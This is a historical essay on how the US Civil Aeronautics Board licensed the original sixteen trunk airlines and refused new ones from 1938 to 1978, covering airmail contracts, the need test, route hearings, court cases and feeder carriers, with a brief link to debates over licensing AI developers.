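# The Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to license new trunk airlines, 1938–1978

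## The airline industry and the licensing law of 1938

The Civil Aeronautics Board (the Board), a United States agency, decided from 1938 to 1978 which companies could fly passengers between states, on which routes and at what fares. Congress created it in 1938 as the Civil Aeronautics Authority. It was renamed in 1940 and closed at the start of 1985. When the law passed, sixteen passenger airlines already flew scheduled domestic routes. They received licences for those routes and became known as the trunk carriers. The Board let no new company join them until the regime was ending, although traffic grew by 14 to 16 percent a year between 1938 and 1977, according to Borenstein and Rose (2014), *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* It admitted other airlines on narrower terms. Congress ended the Board's control of entry and fares with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, but kept a separate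 safety licence, which airlines still need. The Board's history is relevant to a current worry in AI policy that a body licensing the developers of the most capable AI models for safety would end up protecting established developers from new competitors.

### Mail contracts and the first airlines

American airlines began as mail contractors. The Post Office started flying mail in 1918, at first with Army pilots and then with its own. In 1925 the Contract Air Mail Act, usually called the Kelly Act, let it hire private companies, and by 1927 they flew all the airmail. Baltazar, in *Airmail Comes of Age*, a short history for the federal aviation agency, counts more than 45 airlines in the business by 1929 and says mail contracts were their main source of revenue.

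According to Borenstein and Rose, amendments to the Kelly Act allowed the Post Office to award contracts that paid an airline more than the Post Office expected to earn from the mail on the route. Because airlines were paid by the pound, some flew bulk packages and large amounts of junk mail, and one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, sent a cast-iron stove as airmail.

Walter Folger Brown, who became postmaster general in 1929, wanted fewer and stronger airlines. Many of the airmail contractors were small, had little capital and flew old aircraft over short routes. Under the Air Mail Act of 1930, which Brown drafted, the Post Office paid for space in the aircraft instead of the weight of the mail. This favoured companies with large aircraft and gave them a reason to carry passengers as well. A contractor with two years' experience could exchange its contract for rights lasting up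 to ten more years. Brown could also extend or alter routes on his own judgement. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airmail and the Growth of the Airlines* describes his powers under the Act as "almost dictatorial". He called a few airlines to a meeting, later known as the Spoils Conference, and left out many of the small ones. He gave most of the contracts to three companies, the forerunners of United, TWA and American.

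The small operators complained of favouritism, and in 1933 a Senate committee under Hugo Black investigated. In February 1934 President Roosevelt cancelled all the domestic airmail contracts and gave the work to the Army, whose pilots had little practice flying at night or in bad weather. Baltazar puts the toll at 66 crashes and 12 deaths before private airlines resumed carrying the mail.

The Air Mail Act of 1934 required airlines to separate from aircraft manufacturers and barred companies that had held the old mail contracts from obtaining new ones. The ban achieved very little because the companies changed their names. American Airways, for instance, became American Airlines. Three bodies shared supervision of the industry: the Post Office awarded contracts, the Interstate Commerce Commission (the railroad regulator) set the mail rates, and the Bureau of Air Commerce oversaw airways and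 safety.

How much of this was scandal is disputed. In *Airlines and Air Mail*, Van der Linden (2002) argues that Brown's contracts were lawful and part of a deliberate plan to build a national network from a few well-financed companies, which would serve the public under government supervision. He also argues that Brown regulated the airlines in virtually the same way as the Board later did. The survival of the same leading companies through 1934 is some evidence for this. If he is right, Congress in 1938 formalized an existing system of government control rather than imposing control on a free market. The system had rested on one official's discretion, and Congress gave it a statute, public hearings and published decisions.

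Mail pay also gave the government a direct financial interest in the number of airlines. The U.S. Congress' *Civil Aeronautics Act* (1938) required the Board, when setting an airline's mail rate, to consider the airline's "need," meaning the sum that, together with all its other revenue, would let it maintain and develop its service under honest and efficient management. Suppose, for example, that an airline needs $10 million a year and takes in $8 million from passengers, leaving $2 million for mail pay to cover. If a new airline draws away $1 million of those ticket sales and the first airline's costs stay the same, the gap grows to $3 million. If the new airline carries mail at a loss, it has a gap to cover too. Need was one factor among several, so the government's bill would not always have risen dollar for dollar, but officials responsible for the mail budget still had reason to be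 wary of every additional airline.

### Who wanted the Act, and what they feared

The airlines asked for regulation. In the mid-1930s all the scheduled airlines left the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which manufacturers dominated, and formed the Air Transport Association of America. Time's *Transport* column said its purpose was to coordinate schedules, credit, advertising, buying power and engineering data. One of the association's first activities was to lobby for federal regulation, and Borenstein and Rose write that the industry succeeded in obtaining "protective economic regulation" with the 1938 Act.

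Safety was a separate grievance. Crashes had killed prominent people and hurt the reputation of air travel. The big airlines ran most of what little air traffic control existed, and other pilots could ignore their instructions. Time's *Transport* column reported that the association's president, Edgar Gorrell, told an inquiry into air safety that more weather bureaus, beacons, research and staff were needed, at an estimated cost of $14 million. TWA's president complained that the Bureau of Air Commerce changed its beacons without telling the airlines. These requests for equipment and competent supervision did not depend on limiting the number of airlines.

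National defence came up mainly in the dispute over who should hold the new powers. Senator Pat McCarran had designed his bill to keep aviation out of White House control, while Representative Clarence Lea's bill placed it under the executive branch. According to Time's *Transport* column on the new law, the Roosevelt administration argued chiefly that aviation was so closely tied to national defence that the President and his military departments should be able to watch over it. The final Act kept most of what the administration wanted but gave the Board's five members some independence. After the first appointments, members served six-year terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

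The airlines argued that regulation would serve the public by preventing "destructive competition." Starting an airline in the 1920s and 1930s was cheap and subsidies were available, so many small companies entered the industry. Borenstein and Rose describe a fear that too many airlines would split too little traffic and none would prosper. They quote a 1935 federal aviation report that called it "a piece of folly" to let half a dozen airlines "eke out a hand-to-mouth existence" where the traffic would support one first-class service. Other industries made the same case during the Depression, and Congress had regulated trucking on similar grounds in 1935.

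Congress never defined destructive competition, although the 1938 Act opens with 31 definitions. The airlines' recent history was not a fair test of the theory either, because for over a decade the government had paid the airlines, redrawn their routes, cancelled their contracts and then reinstated the service under new rules. Airlines were certainly losing money, but it is hard to tell how much of the instability came from competition and how much from government intervention.

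### Two tests for a route certificate

Under section 401, an airline could not carry the public or the mail between states without a certificate of public convenience and necessity (the route certificate). The Board had to issue one if it found both that the applicant was "fit, willing, and able" to perform the service properly and obey the rules, and that the service was "required by the public convenience and necessity". Otherwise the Board had to refuse.

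The first finding is about the applicant. A company with ample money, sound aircraft and experienced crews that wants to fly between New York and Chicago is fit, willing and able. The second finding, the need test, is about the market: how many people travel between the two cities, who carries them already, and whether the public requires another carrier. The Board could therefore refuse a licence to a fully competent company, even one that was better than the existing airlines.

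Trunk carriers also had to pass the need test to add stops. In June 1940 Pennsylvania-Central Airlines asked to add Youngstown, Ohio, to its route between Pittsburgh and Buffalo. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) reported that the Board refused because the flow of traffic indicated that a stop on another existing route would serve the city better. The refusal had nothing to do with the airline's competence, and on the same day the Board let it add Erie, Pennsylvania, to the route.

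The licensing procedure favoured existing airlines. The Board had to give notice of each application and hold a public hearing, and any "interested person" could file a protest, including an airline that already flew the route. If the Board could not find a need from the evidence, it had to reject the application. The U.S. Congress has since reversed this burden. Under the present statute, the applicant must prove its fitness, and an opponent must prove that the service is inconsistent with the public convenience and necessity. A regular certificate also had no expiry date, and the Board could revoke it only for an intentional violation that the airline failed to correct after being ordered to do so. A grandfather clause exempted existing airlines from the need test on routes they already flew.

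Congress left the Board to decide what the public "required". Section 2 lists the aims the Board had to weigh, including an air system suited to the present and future needs of commerce, the Postal Service and national defence; the highest degree of safety; "sound economic conditions"; reasonable charges without "unfair or destructive competitive practices"; and the encouragement of civil aeronautics generally. The Board therefore had to promote the industry it regulated. The list also includes competition, but only "to the extent necessary to assure the sound development" of the air system. Congress treated competition as a means and let the Board judge how much of it was useful.

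That wording can support quite different policies. Nothing in the Act caps the number of airlines or reserves the main routes for the existing ones, and a Board that thought more competition would develop the system could have licensed more companies. In one of its first big decisions, in June 1940, the Board stopped United, a leading airline, from taking control of Western Air Express, the only independent north-south airline west of the Rocky Mountains. According to a summary in the Civil Aeronautics Authority's journal, the Board said Congress meant to guard the industry against both unrestrained competition and monopoly, and held that a "reasonably balanced system" in each region would best keep up constructive competition. The Board used the clause here to preserve a competitor, but balance among existing airlines does not require admitting new ones, and the same reasoning could be used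 to keep them out.

### What the Board controlled

The route certificate was the centre of a much larger set of powers, most of them in Title IV of the Act.

| Matter | Rule under the 1938 Act |
|---|---|
| Entry | An airline needed a certificate before it could fly between states (section 401). |
| Routes | Each certificate named the end points and intermediate stops, and the Board could attach conditions (401). |
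| Exit | An airline could not abandon a route unless the Board found this to be in the public interest (401). |
| Fares | Airlines filed their fares, normally gave 30 days' notice of a change and could charge neither more nor less (403). The Board could prescribe fares (1002). |
| Subsidy | The Board fixed mail pay, partly according to each airline's need (406). |
| Mergers | Airlines needed the Board's approval to merge or to buy control of one another (408). |
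| Agreements | Airlines filed their agreements on fares, schedules or pooled earnings, and the Board approved or disapproved them (412). |
| Exemptions | The Board could excuse an airline from these rules if its operations were limited or unusual and the rules were an undue burden on it (416). |

Congress had earlier worried about airlines earning too much, but when it gave the Board power over fares, it also wanted to make sure that they earned enough. Borenstein and Rose point out that the 1934 law had dealt with maximum rates and excess profits, whereas the Board could set minimum fares as well.

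The law allowed airlines to agree to compete less, with the Board's approval. The agreements they had to file included those for "preventing, or otherwise eliminating destructive, oppressive, or wasteful competition". The Board had to approve any agreement that it did not find unlawful or adverse to the public interest, and section 414 then exempted the parties from the antitrust laws as far as was necessary to carry out the agreement.

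Section 401 barred the Board from using a certificate to restrict an airline's right to add or change "schedules, equipment, accommodations, and facilities". An airline with authority to fly from Chicago to Denver could choose its aircraft, cabin fittings and number of daily flights. But it could not add a stop in Omaha or cut the fare on its own.

### The separate licence for safety

Federal safety regulation predated the Board. The Commerce Department had been making safety rules under the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and Congress carried that work into the 1938 law as Title VI. Section 604 provided for an "air carrier operating certificate" (the safety certificate), which the regulator had to issue if an applicant showed that it was properly equipped and able to operate safely under the rules. The applicant did not have to show that its service was needed, so a safety official could turn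 an airline away for bad maintenance but not because two other airlines already served the route.

An airline needed both a route certificate and a safety certificate, and the two inquiries overlapped a little. Fitness for a route certificate was plainly related to safe operation, and both certificates listed the places the airline could serve. For the first two years, one agency also had charge of both. Under the 1938 Act, that agency combined the five members who later became the Board with an Administrator and a three-member Air Safety Board, which investigated accidents.

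In the summer of 1940 President Roosevelt's reorganisation plans divided these responsibilities between the Board and the Administrator, who was now in the Commerce Department. The Board kept all economic regulation and took over accident investigation. According to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's journal, the Board would also write the safety rules and decide whether to suspend or revoke safety certificates, while the Administrator would inspect the airlines and issue or deny the certificates. From then on a would-be airline had to deal with both the Board, which judged whether it was needed, and the Administrator, who applied the Board's safety standards.

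Accidents led to the next change. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, was then studying the country's airways and later recommended a single independent agency for air traffic control and safety. Two more collisions, in April and May 1958, led Congress to act sooner, and Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act that August. It created the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA), since renamed the Federal Aviation Administration, which issued safety certificates and took over the writing of safety rules from the Board. Curtis had wanted the FAA to investigate accidents too, but the Board kept that task until Congress gave it to a new National Transportation Safety Board in 1966.

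The U.S. Congress left the economic licence intact in the 1958 Act. It kept a separate title for economic regulation, which still began with the certificate of public convenience and necessity. A company that met all the FAA's requirements still could not sell seats from New York to Chicago unless the Board found that the public required another airline or granted the company an exemption.

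## How existing airlines were licensed and newcomers refused, 1939–1974

The first route certificates went to companies that were already flying. To claim one under the grandfather clause, a domestic airline had to prove it had run a genuine service before the 1938 Act. Between February 1939 and March 1941 the Board ruled on 23 such claims and rejected three. Airline Feeder System, on the east coast, and Condor Air Lines, in the San Francisco Bay Area, had interrupted their services and were financially weak. The third, Railway Express Agency, forwarded freight on other companies' airlines and flew no aircraft itself.

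Four of the twenty successful applicants soon disappeared. Mayflower Airlines, which had flown to Cape Cod and the nearby islands, never used its certificate and merged into Northeast Airlines in 1944. Tri-State Aviation, which was licensed only to carry freight, kept postponing its first flight until the Board revoked its certificate in 1943. Marquette Airlines, which linked St. Louis and Detroit, sold itself to TWA in 1940. A small company that flew two amphibious aircraft between Los Angeles and Santa Catalina Island stopped flying in 1942 because of the war.

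The other sixteen became the trunk carriers. They varied enormously in size, as their capacity in 1948 shows. (A seat-mile is one seat flown one mile.)

| Trunk carrier | Seat-miles in 1948 (millions) | Position in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 2,242 | Independent |
| TWA | 1,907 | Independent |
| United | 1,844 | Independent |
| Eastern | 1,678 | Independent |
| Northwest | 683 | Independent |
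| Pennsylvania-Central, later Capital | 563 | Merged into United, 1961 |
| Braniff | 358 | Independent |
| Delta | 352 | Independent |
| National | 256 | Independent |
| Chicago and Southern | 216 | Merged into Delta, 1953 |
| Western | 196 | Independent |
| Mid-Continent | 159 | Merged into Braniff, 1952 |
| Continental | 116 | Independent |
| Northeast | 108 | Merged into Delta, 1972 |
| Colonial | 95 | Merged into Eastern, 1956 |
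| Inland | 46 | Merged into Western, 1952 |

Airlines belonged to the group because of their operations in 1938, regardless of size, and a company that started later could not join by growing. The four largest airlines flew about 71 percent of the group's seat-miles. American had nearly 24 times the capacity of Colonial and almost 50 times that of Inland.

### The Board's early doctrine

In a handful of decisions in 1940 and 1941, the Board explained how it would apply the need test to new routes. Two lawyers on its staff, Highsaw and Burt, reviewed those decisions in *Competition Under the Civil Aeronautics Act* (1945).

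In the first of these cases, Northwest Airlines applied for new routes in the upper Midwest. The Board wrote that Congress had not meant to freeze the air system in its present pattern, but did want "firm control" over new routes to prevent a scramble for them and the wasteful duplication of services that had occurred in other kinds of transport. The Board let Northwest fly from Minneapolis and St. Paul to Duluth and Superior and refused the rest. In another early case, it stopped Eastern from flying between Miami and Tampa, which National already served, and said that too much competition could do as much harm as too little.

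The decision that mattered most to newcomers came in 1941, in a case about additional service to Atlanta and Birmingham. Pennsylvania-Central, a trunk carrier, and the newly formed Dixie Airlines both wanted to fly between Pittsburgh and Birmingham. The Board chose Pennsylvania-Central, largely because this would spare passengers a change of airline. Pennsylvania-Central already flew from Buffalo to Pittsburgh, for example, so someone going from Buffalo to Birmingham could stay with it the whole way instead of switching to Dixie in Pittsburgh.

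In its opinion, quoted by Highsaw and Burt, the Board acknowledged that the same considerations would apply whenever an existing airline competed for a new route against a company without operating experience. It thought there were already enough airlines to prevent monopoly on the average new route, and that under proper supervision they could supply whatever competition the Act called for. Unless a case offered a positive reason to admit a newcomer, the Board saw "no inherent desirability of increasing the present number of carriers".

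Convenient connections are a real benefit, and Pennsylvania-Central could offer more of them. But a new airline has no connecting routes, so it could never win on this ground against an established one. It also could not easily gain the experience it lacked, because it needed a certificate to fly a scheduled interstate route.

The Board did find a positive reason to license a newcomer in a few cases. In 1940 it licensed All American Aviation for a specialised service that the existing airlines had not tried to develop. Those airlines claimed a prior right to provide any addition to the country's air system, which the Board called untenable. In the same year it gave American Export Airlines a temporary certificate to cross the Atlantic, because it could not find that Pan American's monopoly of American service there was in the public interest. In 1943 it licensed Essair to fly between Amarillo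 and Houston as a feeder to the larger airlines. Each newcomer either offered a service that no existing airline provided or challenged a single company. On the main domestic routes a newcomer could seldom claim to do either, because several trunk carriers were usually ready to expand.

American Export's case also led to a rule that made it very hard for shipping lines and railroads to start airlines, although they had money and experience of carrying the public. A steamship company owned most of American Export, and Pan American challenged that ownership in court. The Board had thought that the Act restricted such ownership only when a company bought a working airline, but an appeals court disagreed in 1941. The Board then ordered the steamship company to give up control, and announced that any company from another branch of transport would have to show that its flights would be "auxiliary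 and supplementary" to its main business.

By 1943 the Board sounded friendlier to competition. In a case about service along the California coast, it said there should be a strong, though not conclusive, presumption in favour of competition on any route with enough traffic to support it. Highsaw and Burt welcomed the change but noted that the Board's decisions were more conservative than its language. By their count, which must have left out All American, it approved new routes for existing airlines in only 19 cases between 1938 and 1943 and admitted no new domestic carriers. They expected much more competition after the war and thought that new airlines "will and should be permitted to enter the field".

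They were right about competition among the existing airlines but wrong about newcomers on the main routes. In 1957 a lawyer named William C. Burt, presumably the same man, represented in court a low-fare airline that the Board had turned away.

### How the Board handled an application

A newcomer first filed an application naming the places it wanted to serve. *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), a briefing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, described the procedure that followed as long and its outcome as uncertain.

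Applicants could wait years for a hearing because the Board controlled its own calendar. TWA applied in 1945 to add Denver to its transcontinental routes, but the Board did not hold the preliminary conference for the resulting case, the Denver Service Case, until February 1953. TWA had a national network to support it while it waited, unlike a company applying for its first scheduled route.

When the Board did take up an application, it usually held what it called an area proceeding, in which it heard together all the applications for routes within a part of the country it had defined. Court rulings encouraged this practice. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled, in a dispute over radio licences, that an agency must hear two applications together if it can grant only one of them. Lower courts extended the rule to airlines competing for a route that would support only one more airline.

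The Board's area proceeding on service between the Great Lakes and Florida, which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit reviewed in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1959), shows how large these cases could be. Ten airlines made 42 route applications, and five more airlines and 40 civic bodies intervened. The hearing took eight weeks and produced a record of 16,000 pages. The Board set the boundaries of the case in November 1955 and issued its opinion at the end of September 1958. Nashville wanted better service but lay just outside the boundary, so the Board did not consider its needs.

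Joint hearings gave a newcomer some protection, because the Board had to hear rival applicants before awarding a route to one of them. But the Board decided which applications to hear together, and it could divide a newcomer's plan among several cases. It did this to North American Airlines, a group of large nonskeds (airlines that had begun under an exemption for non-scheduled flying). In April 1953, according to the D.C. Circuit's *North Am. Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1957), the group applied for routes that included one from San Francisco to New York through Los Angeles, Denver and Chicago. It planned to sell cheap coach seats between large cities.

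The Board split North American's application, putting the part west of Chicago into the Denver case, the part east of Chicago into a separate New York–Chicago case, and another part into a third. A year later North American objected. Its rivals already had routes east of Chicago, and if they won new ones in the west they could join the two and fly nonstop from the eastern cities. North American asked the Board either to consider its eastern routes in the same case or to leave that nonstop service out of the case. The Board said the request came too late and would make the case too large. Its rules required such requests by the preliminary conference, which in the Denver case had taken place before North American applied. The Board had excused that delay once and would not do so again. Trunk carriers also fought over which applications should be heard together, as Delta did in the D.C. Circuit's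 *Delta Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1955), but they did so to enlarge networks they already had.

Existing airlines could oppose an application as well as file a competing one. They intervened even on small matters. In October 1952 one of the North American companies asked to operate under its corporate name, North American Airlines, instead of as Twentieth Century Airlines. According to *North American Airlines v. Civil Aeronautics Board*, American Airlines joined the case to argue that the name infringed on its own and was unfair competition. Cities and politicians also took sides. Several of the members of Congress who appeared at the final argument in the Great Lakes case supported Northwest, which won the route from Chicago to Miami.

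An examiner, who presided much like a trial judge, heard the evidence and wrote the first decision. In the Great Lakes case, that decision ran to 378 pages. In the Denver case, North American told the examiner that the country needed a new trunk carrier and that its record with low fares was unique. The examiner replied that the Board's basic problem was still to increase competition while making the existing carriers self-sustaining. He also cited an earlier case in which the Board had recognised the benefits of coach service but had not concluded that it should license the airlines offering that service.

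The Board's members then heard argument and voted. In large cases they took a tentative vote, had an opinion drafted to support it, and voted again. They had begun to announce the tentative result in a press release because the news always leaked. In the Great Lakes case, the announcement came six months before the opinion, which reached exactly the same result. Eastern complained that the Board had decided first and found its reasons later. The court declined to endorse the practice but held that the Board had still been free to change its mind.

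In the Denver case the Board gave new routes to Continental and Western, largely because it wanted to strengthen them, and found that North American's services would be less effective. It added that North American had broken the Board's rules, so it could not find the company "willing" to obey them in future. That last reason concerned the applicant's own conduct, but the wish to strengthen Continental and Western would have counted even against a newcomer that had never broken a rule.

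The Board could reject a newcomer without making any finding about it. Capitol Airways, which mostly flew charters for the military, applied for two of the Florida routes in the Great Lakes case. (It had no connection with Capital Airlines, the trunk carrier.) The Board gave the routes to Northwest and Delta and never ruled on whether Capitol was fit to fly them or whether the public needed the service it proposed. The Second Circuit found no error. It held that the Act required such findings before the Board could grant a certificate, but that once the Board had chosen a better applicant, it did not have to make them for the others.

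The last step was an appeal to the courts, which rarely second-guessed the Board's choice among applicants. In 1950 the US Supreme Court restored an award that a lower court had overturned, because substantial evidence supported the Board's finding that the winner was better qualified than its rival. In 1957 the D.C. Circuit likewise upheld the refusal of North American because the Board had valid reasons for preferring the other airlines. The court did not consider whether North American was willing to obey the rules. Applicants could appeal only a final order, so a court dismissed Eastern's early petition challenging the boundaries of the Great Lakes case.

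### World Airways and the $89 fare

World Airways, based in Oakland, California, was the largest of the supplemental carriers, as the law by then called the nonskeds. It was certificated to fly charters but could not sell individual tickets on a scheduled route. It had sold such tickets earlier, and *Metro Airport News* puts its transcontinental fare in 1952 at $85. In about 1967, when it had six Boeing 707s and more on the way, it asked the Board for authority to fly scheduled nonstop flights from coast to coast, according to *Time*'s "Airlines" column. It still had no such route in 1975.

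World Airways applied again on April 2, 1975. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *World Airways, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1976), the company planned to connect Newark and Baltimore with Oakland and Ontario, near Los Angeles. It would avoid the main airports, put more seats in each aircraft and fill more of them, and charge $89 one way. It also told the Board that it would not give up its charter certificates.

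On January 23, 1976, the Board dismissed World Airways' application, saying that the law did not allow it to give a scheduled route to an airline with a charter certificate. It did not consider whether the public needed an $89 fare or whether World could provide it.

The Board argued that Congress must have intended two separate classes of airline, with no company in both. It relied on amendments passed in 1962 to put the charter airlines on a proper legal footing, which barred airlines with scheduled routes from obtaining charter certificates. The Board conceded that Congress had added this restriction to protect the young charter industry from domination by the powerful scheduled airlines. Nothing in the text stopped a charter airline from obtaining a scheduled route.

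The Board gave several reasons why an airline could not hold both a scheduled and a supplemental (charter) certificate. Some provisions imposed special requirements on supplemental carriers, and an airline with both certificates would seem to be both subject to them and exempt. Congress had also dropped a clause, passed by the Senate, that would have let the Board include a limited number of scheduled flights in a charter certificate. And if the order in which certificates were granted mattered, a new company that applied for both could hold both if the Board decided the charter application first, but only one if it decided the scheduled application first. The Board found it inconceivable that Congress had wanted something so important to depend on procedure.

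The court rejected all of these arguments on December 8, 1976. It held that the special requirements could reasonably apply either to a company's charter flights alone or to everything it did, and that the Board could choose. When Congress dropped the Senate clause, it was objecting to scheduled flying on a charter licence, not to scheduled flying by an airline that had passed the ordinary tests for the route. A House committee had recommended ordinary certificates for routes with a lasting shortage of seats. The Board also controlled the order of its decisions and could use that control to serve the purpose of the law. The judges required persuasive evidence that Congress had shut out "an entire class of potential entrants", and they found none.

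The court stressed that it had decided a narrow question, and sent World's application back for the Board to consider on its merits. Twenty months after filing, World had won the right to a hearing but not a route. Eight airlines, seven of them trunk carriers, had joined the court case.

World could perhaps have avoided the dispute by offering to surrender its charter certificates, but that would have meant giving up its existing business for a kind of licence that no newcomer had ever received. The Board's interpretation would also have forced every other charter airline to make the same choice. Charter airlines were among the few companies outside the trunk group with large jets and experience of flying them over long distances.

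### The number of refusals

Ascik reported in January 1978 that 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, often to offer lower fares on new routes, and that the Board had granted none. The figure usually appears as 79 applications between 1950 and 1974. Ascik cites no source for it. It may come from the Senate inquiry into the Board that Edward Kennedy led in 1975, which would have been a good opportunity to compile such a count. Kennedy (1976), in *The American Airlines Industry and the Necessity of Deregulation*, says his subcommittee heard 72 witnesses over ten days and sent extensive questionnaires to the Board and each airline.

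Another account gives the number as nearly one hundred. The counts most likely differ because they start at different dates, since a count from 1950 leaves out Dixie and the other companies the Board turned away in the 1940s. Some companies also applied more than once, so a count of applications is higher than a count of airlines.

We can't tell from the 79 applications and zero approvals how many good airlines the country missed. Some of the applicants may have been too poor or too badly run to succeed, and the Board often had no need to find out. The 79 include both companies that lost after a full hearing and companies whose applications the Board dismissed without one, but they leave out anyone who looked at the record and decided not to apply. The lack of approvals is more informative than the number of applications, because it shows that in a quarter of a century of rapid growth, the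 Board never found that the public required a new trunk carrier.

The list of companies that could fly scheduled passengers on the main interstate routes on full terms stayed fixed. It effectively closed when the Act passed in 1938, because a company that had not been flying by then could not use the grandfather clause. The Board approved the last of the sixteen grandfather claims, Colonial's, in January 1940. The routes still changed constantly, and the number of airlines grew. Ascik counts 298 in early 1978, of which 86 had entered the market since 1938.

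A certificate could keep other airlines out of a market even if its holder did not use it. In 1976, according to Board statistics that Ascik cites, the licensed airlines were not providing nonstop service in 124 of the 500 largest nonstop markets for which airlines held certificates. A newcomer that wanted to serve one of these markets still had to prove that the public required the service.

### New routes and mergers among the trunk carriers

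As traffic grew, the Board gave most of the valuable new routes to airlines it had already licensed. Borenstein and Rose write that it often chose the financially weaker ones and used good routes to reward airlines for serving places where they made little money. A profitable route could help a struggling airline cover its losses elsewhere, which reduced its need for subsidy.

Until 1958 only Eastern and Delta flew between Chicago and Miami, and Eastern had the only single-airline service from Miami to Detroit, Cleveland and Pittsburgh. In the Great Lakes case, the Board admitted Northwest to the Chicago route and Delta to the Detroit route, and let Capital fly to Miami from Cleveland, Pittsburgh and Buffalo. All three were much smaller than Eastern. In 1961, in a case about routes across the southern United States, the Board let Delta fly from Atlanta to Los Angeles and San Francisco, and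 National from Miami to Los Angeles. It allowed no competition on these new routes for the time being because the airlines were still struggling to pay for their first jets.

The larger airlines also won routes. In the dispute that led to the D.C. Circuit case *Delta Air Lines, Inc., Petitioner*, the Board had given TWA a new route from St. Louis to Miami and other points on the Florida coast.

The Board's opinions were less strict than the rule Borenstein and Rose describe, that a trunk carrier had to show it would not harm the airline already on a route. In a 1944 decision quoted by Highsaw and Burt, the Board let American add stops at Tulsa and Oklahoma City at TWA's expense. It said that as the system grew, it would become harder to authorise new services without affecting other airlines, and that TWA's loss was too small to outweigh the public benefit. In the Great Lakes case it likewise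 judged that Eastern could afford the loss. The Board was therefore willing to expose existing airlines to some competition, but only from other existing airlines.

Competition on individual routes remained limited. Borenstein and Rose cite a study of the 100 busiest city pairs in 1958. One airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of them, and two airlines together had at least 90 percent on another 57. The three largest carriers together had at least 90 percent on all but two of the 100 routes.

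The awards helped some of the smaller trunk carriers catch up. Between 1948 and 1978, Delta's capacity grew more than 100-fold and American's about 20-fold. The four largest airlines of 1948 had 71 percent of the trunk carriers' seat-miles that year and about 62 percent in 1978, although the figures for the two years may not cover exactly the same services.

Between 1952 and 1972 six trunk carriers merged into others, and since the Board licensed nobody to replace them, each merger permanently reduced the group. Some mergers also undid the Board's own work. Capital merged into United less than three years after the Board had given it new routes to Miami, so those routes went to one of the largest airlines in the country. The Board did not approve every merger. It kept United from buying Western in 1940, and it blocked TWA's purchase of Marquette until TWA agreed to pay less.

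Six mergers reduced the sixteen original airlines to ten. Borenstein and Rose, following an earlier study, say that eleven were still operating in the late 1970s. That figure may be out of date, since there were eleven until Northeast merged into Delta in 1972. Or it may include Pan American, which was comparable in size but had no domestic routes in 1938 and was never one of the sixteen.

### The halt in route hearings

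The Board twice stopped considering most new routes. It first did so on December 12, 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when it announced that it would take no further action on applications for new certificates unless they involved some special national interest. It resumed work on them on August 29, 1942. Highsaw and Burt thought the pause reasonable, since the airlines had no spare aircraft for new routes.

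The second halt came in the early 1970s, when the Board all but stopped holding hearings on new routes. Critics called it the route moratorium. Air travel was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, and the airlines had more seats than they could fill. The halt affected both trunk carriers that wanted to expand and companies that wanted to enter, but the trunk carriers could keep flying their existing routes.

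A newcomer whose application the Board did not act on was in some ways worse off than North American or Capitol had been in the 1950s. Those companies had received a decision they could challenge in court, but without a final order, a newcomer usually had nothing to appeal.

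## Airlines admitted on restricted terms, 1943–1978

While the trunk group stayed closed, the Board licensed dozens of other airlines and let many more fly without a route certificate. They included local service carriers for small cities, nonscheduled airlines, cargo airlines and operators of very small aircraft. The Board limited where they could fly, how often, what they could carry or how large their aircraft could be. These limits mostly kept them out of the trunk carriers' business.

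### Feeder airlines for small cities

By January 1944 the Board had received 435 applications from would-be feeder airlines, which planned to link small cities with each other and with places where passengers could change to a trunk carrier. But small cities had little air traffic. The Board's examiners looked at 88 cities of fewer than 50,000 people that had air service in September 1940. Those with under 10,000 people averaged four passengers a day, arrivals and departures combined, according to *The Effect of Regulation on the Cost Performance and Growth Strategies* (Eads, 1972). Those with more than 20,000 averaged only about 13.

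The trunk carriers said they should provide the new service themselves. The examiners accepted that these carriers had experience, could spread their overheads over more flights, and could use profits from long routes to cover losses on short ones, but they recommended new companies. In July 1944 the Board agreed. It expected the trunk carriers to use the large aircraft they already flew on long routes, whereas a company organised for small cities might find a cheaper way to serve them. When National later offered to have its co-pilots sell tickets and load luggage at some Florida stops, the Board still chose a newcomer, Florida Airways. The trunk carriers' experience and connections had counted heavily against Dixie in 1941, but they did not decide the matter on routes that were likely to lose money.

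The Board called the plan an experiment. Between 1943 and 1950 it issued temporary certificates, normally for three years, to 24 companies. Several never began service, including a Cleveland taxi company that had planned to use helicopters.

The Board had a good deal of freedom in choosing among applicants, and could even license a newcomer for routes it had not requested. In the southeastern states, 25 companies filed about 45 applications, and two of them, Piedmont and State Airlines, competed for feeder routes. Piedmont had asked for routes running mostly north and south on the eastern side of the Appalachians. The Board instead gave it routes across the mountains, much like those State had planned. These routes included only nine of the 39 places Piedmont had proposed to serve. The D.C. Circuit overturned the award in *State Airlines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (1949) because Piedmont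 had neither applied for these routes nor shown that it could fly them. The US Supreme Court restored the award the next year, holding that Congress had left the Board free to work out its own application procedures.

To protect the trunk carriers' traffic, the certificates required a feeder airline to stop at every place on its route on every flight. Southwest Airways, for example, could fly between Los Angeles and San Francisco, one of the busiest markets in the country, but only with eight stops on the way. The Board feared that without such a rule the new airlines would neglect the small cities and compete for passengers between the large ones. The examiners had advised against the rule because it would also slow people travelling from a small town to a large one. They suggested milder restrictions, which the Board ignored.

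The Board began to relax the rule in 1946, when it let Pioneer (formerly Essair, the first feeder airline) run extra flights between neighbouring stops. Trunk carriers also served some of those stops, so Pioneer could now compete for their passengers, and this helped it when its certificate came up for renewal. The following figures, which Eads took mostly from the Board's traffic survey for March 1948, compare Pioneer with Florida Airways.

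| March 1948 | Florida Airways | Pioneer |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | About 920 | 6,251 |
| Share travelling to or from a city with no other airline | 63% | 16% |
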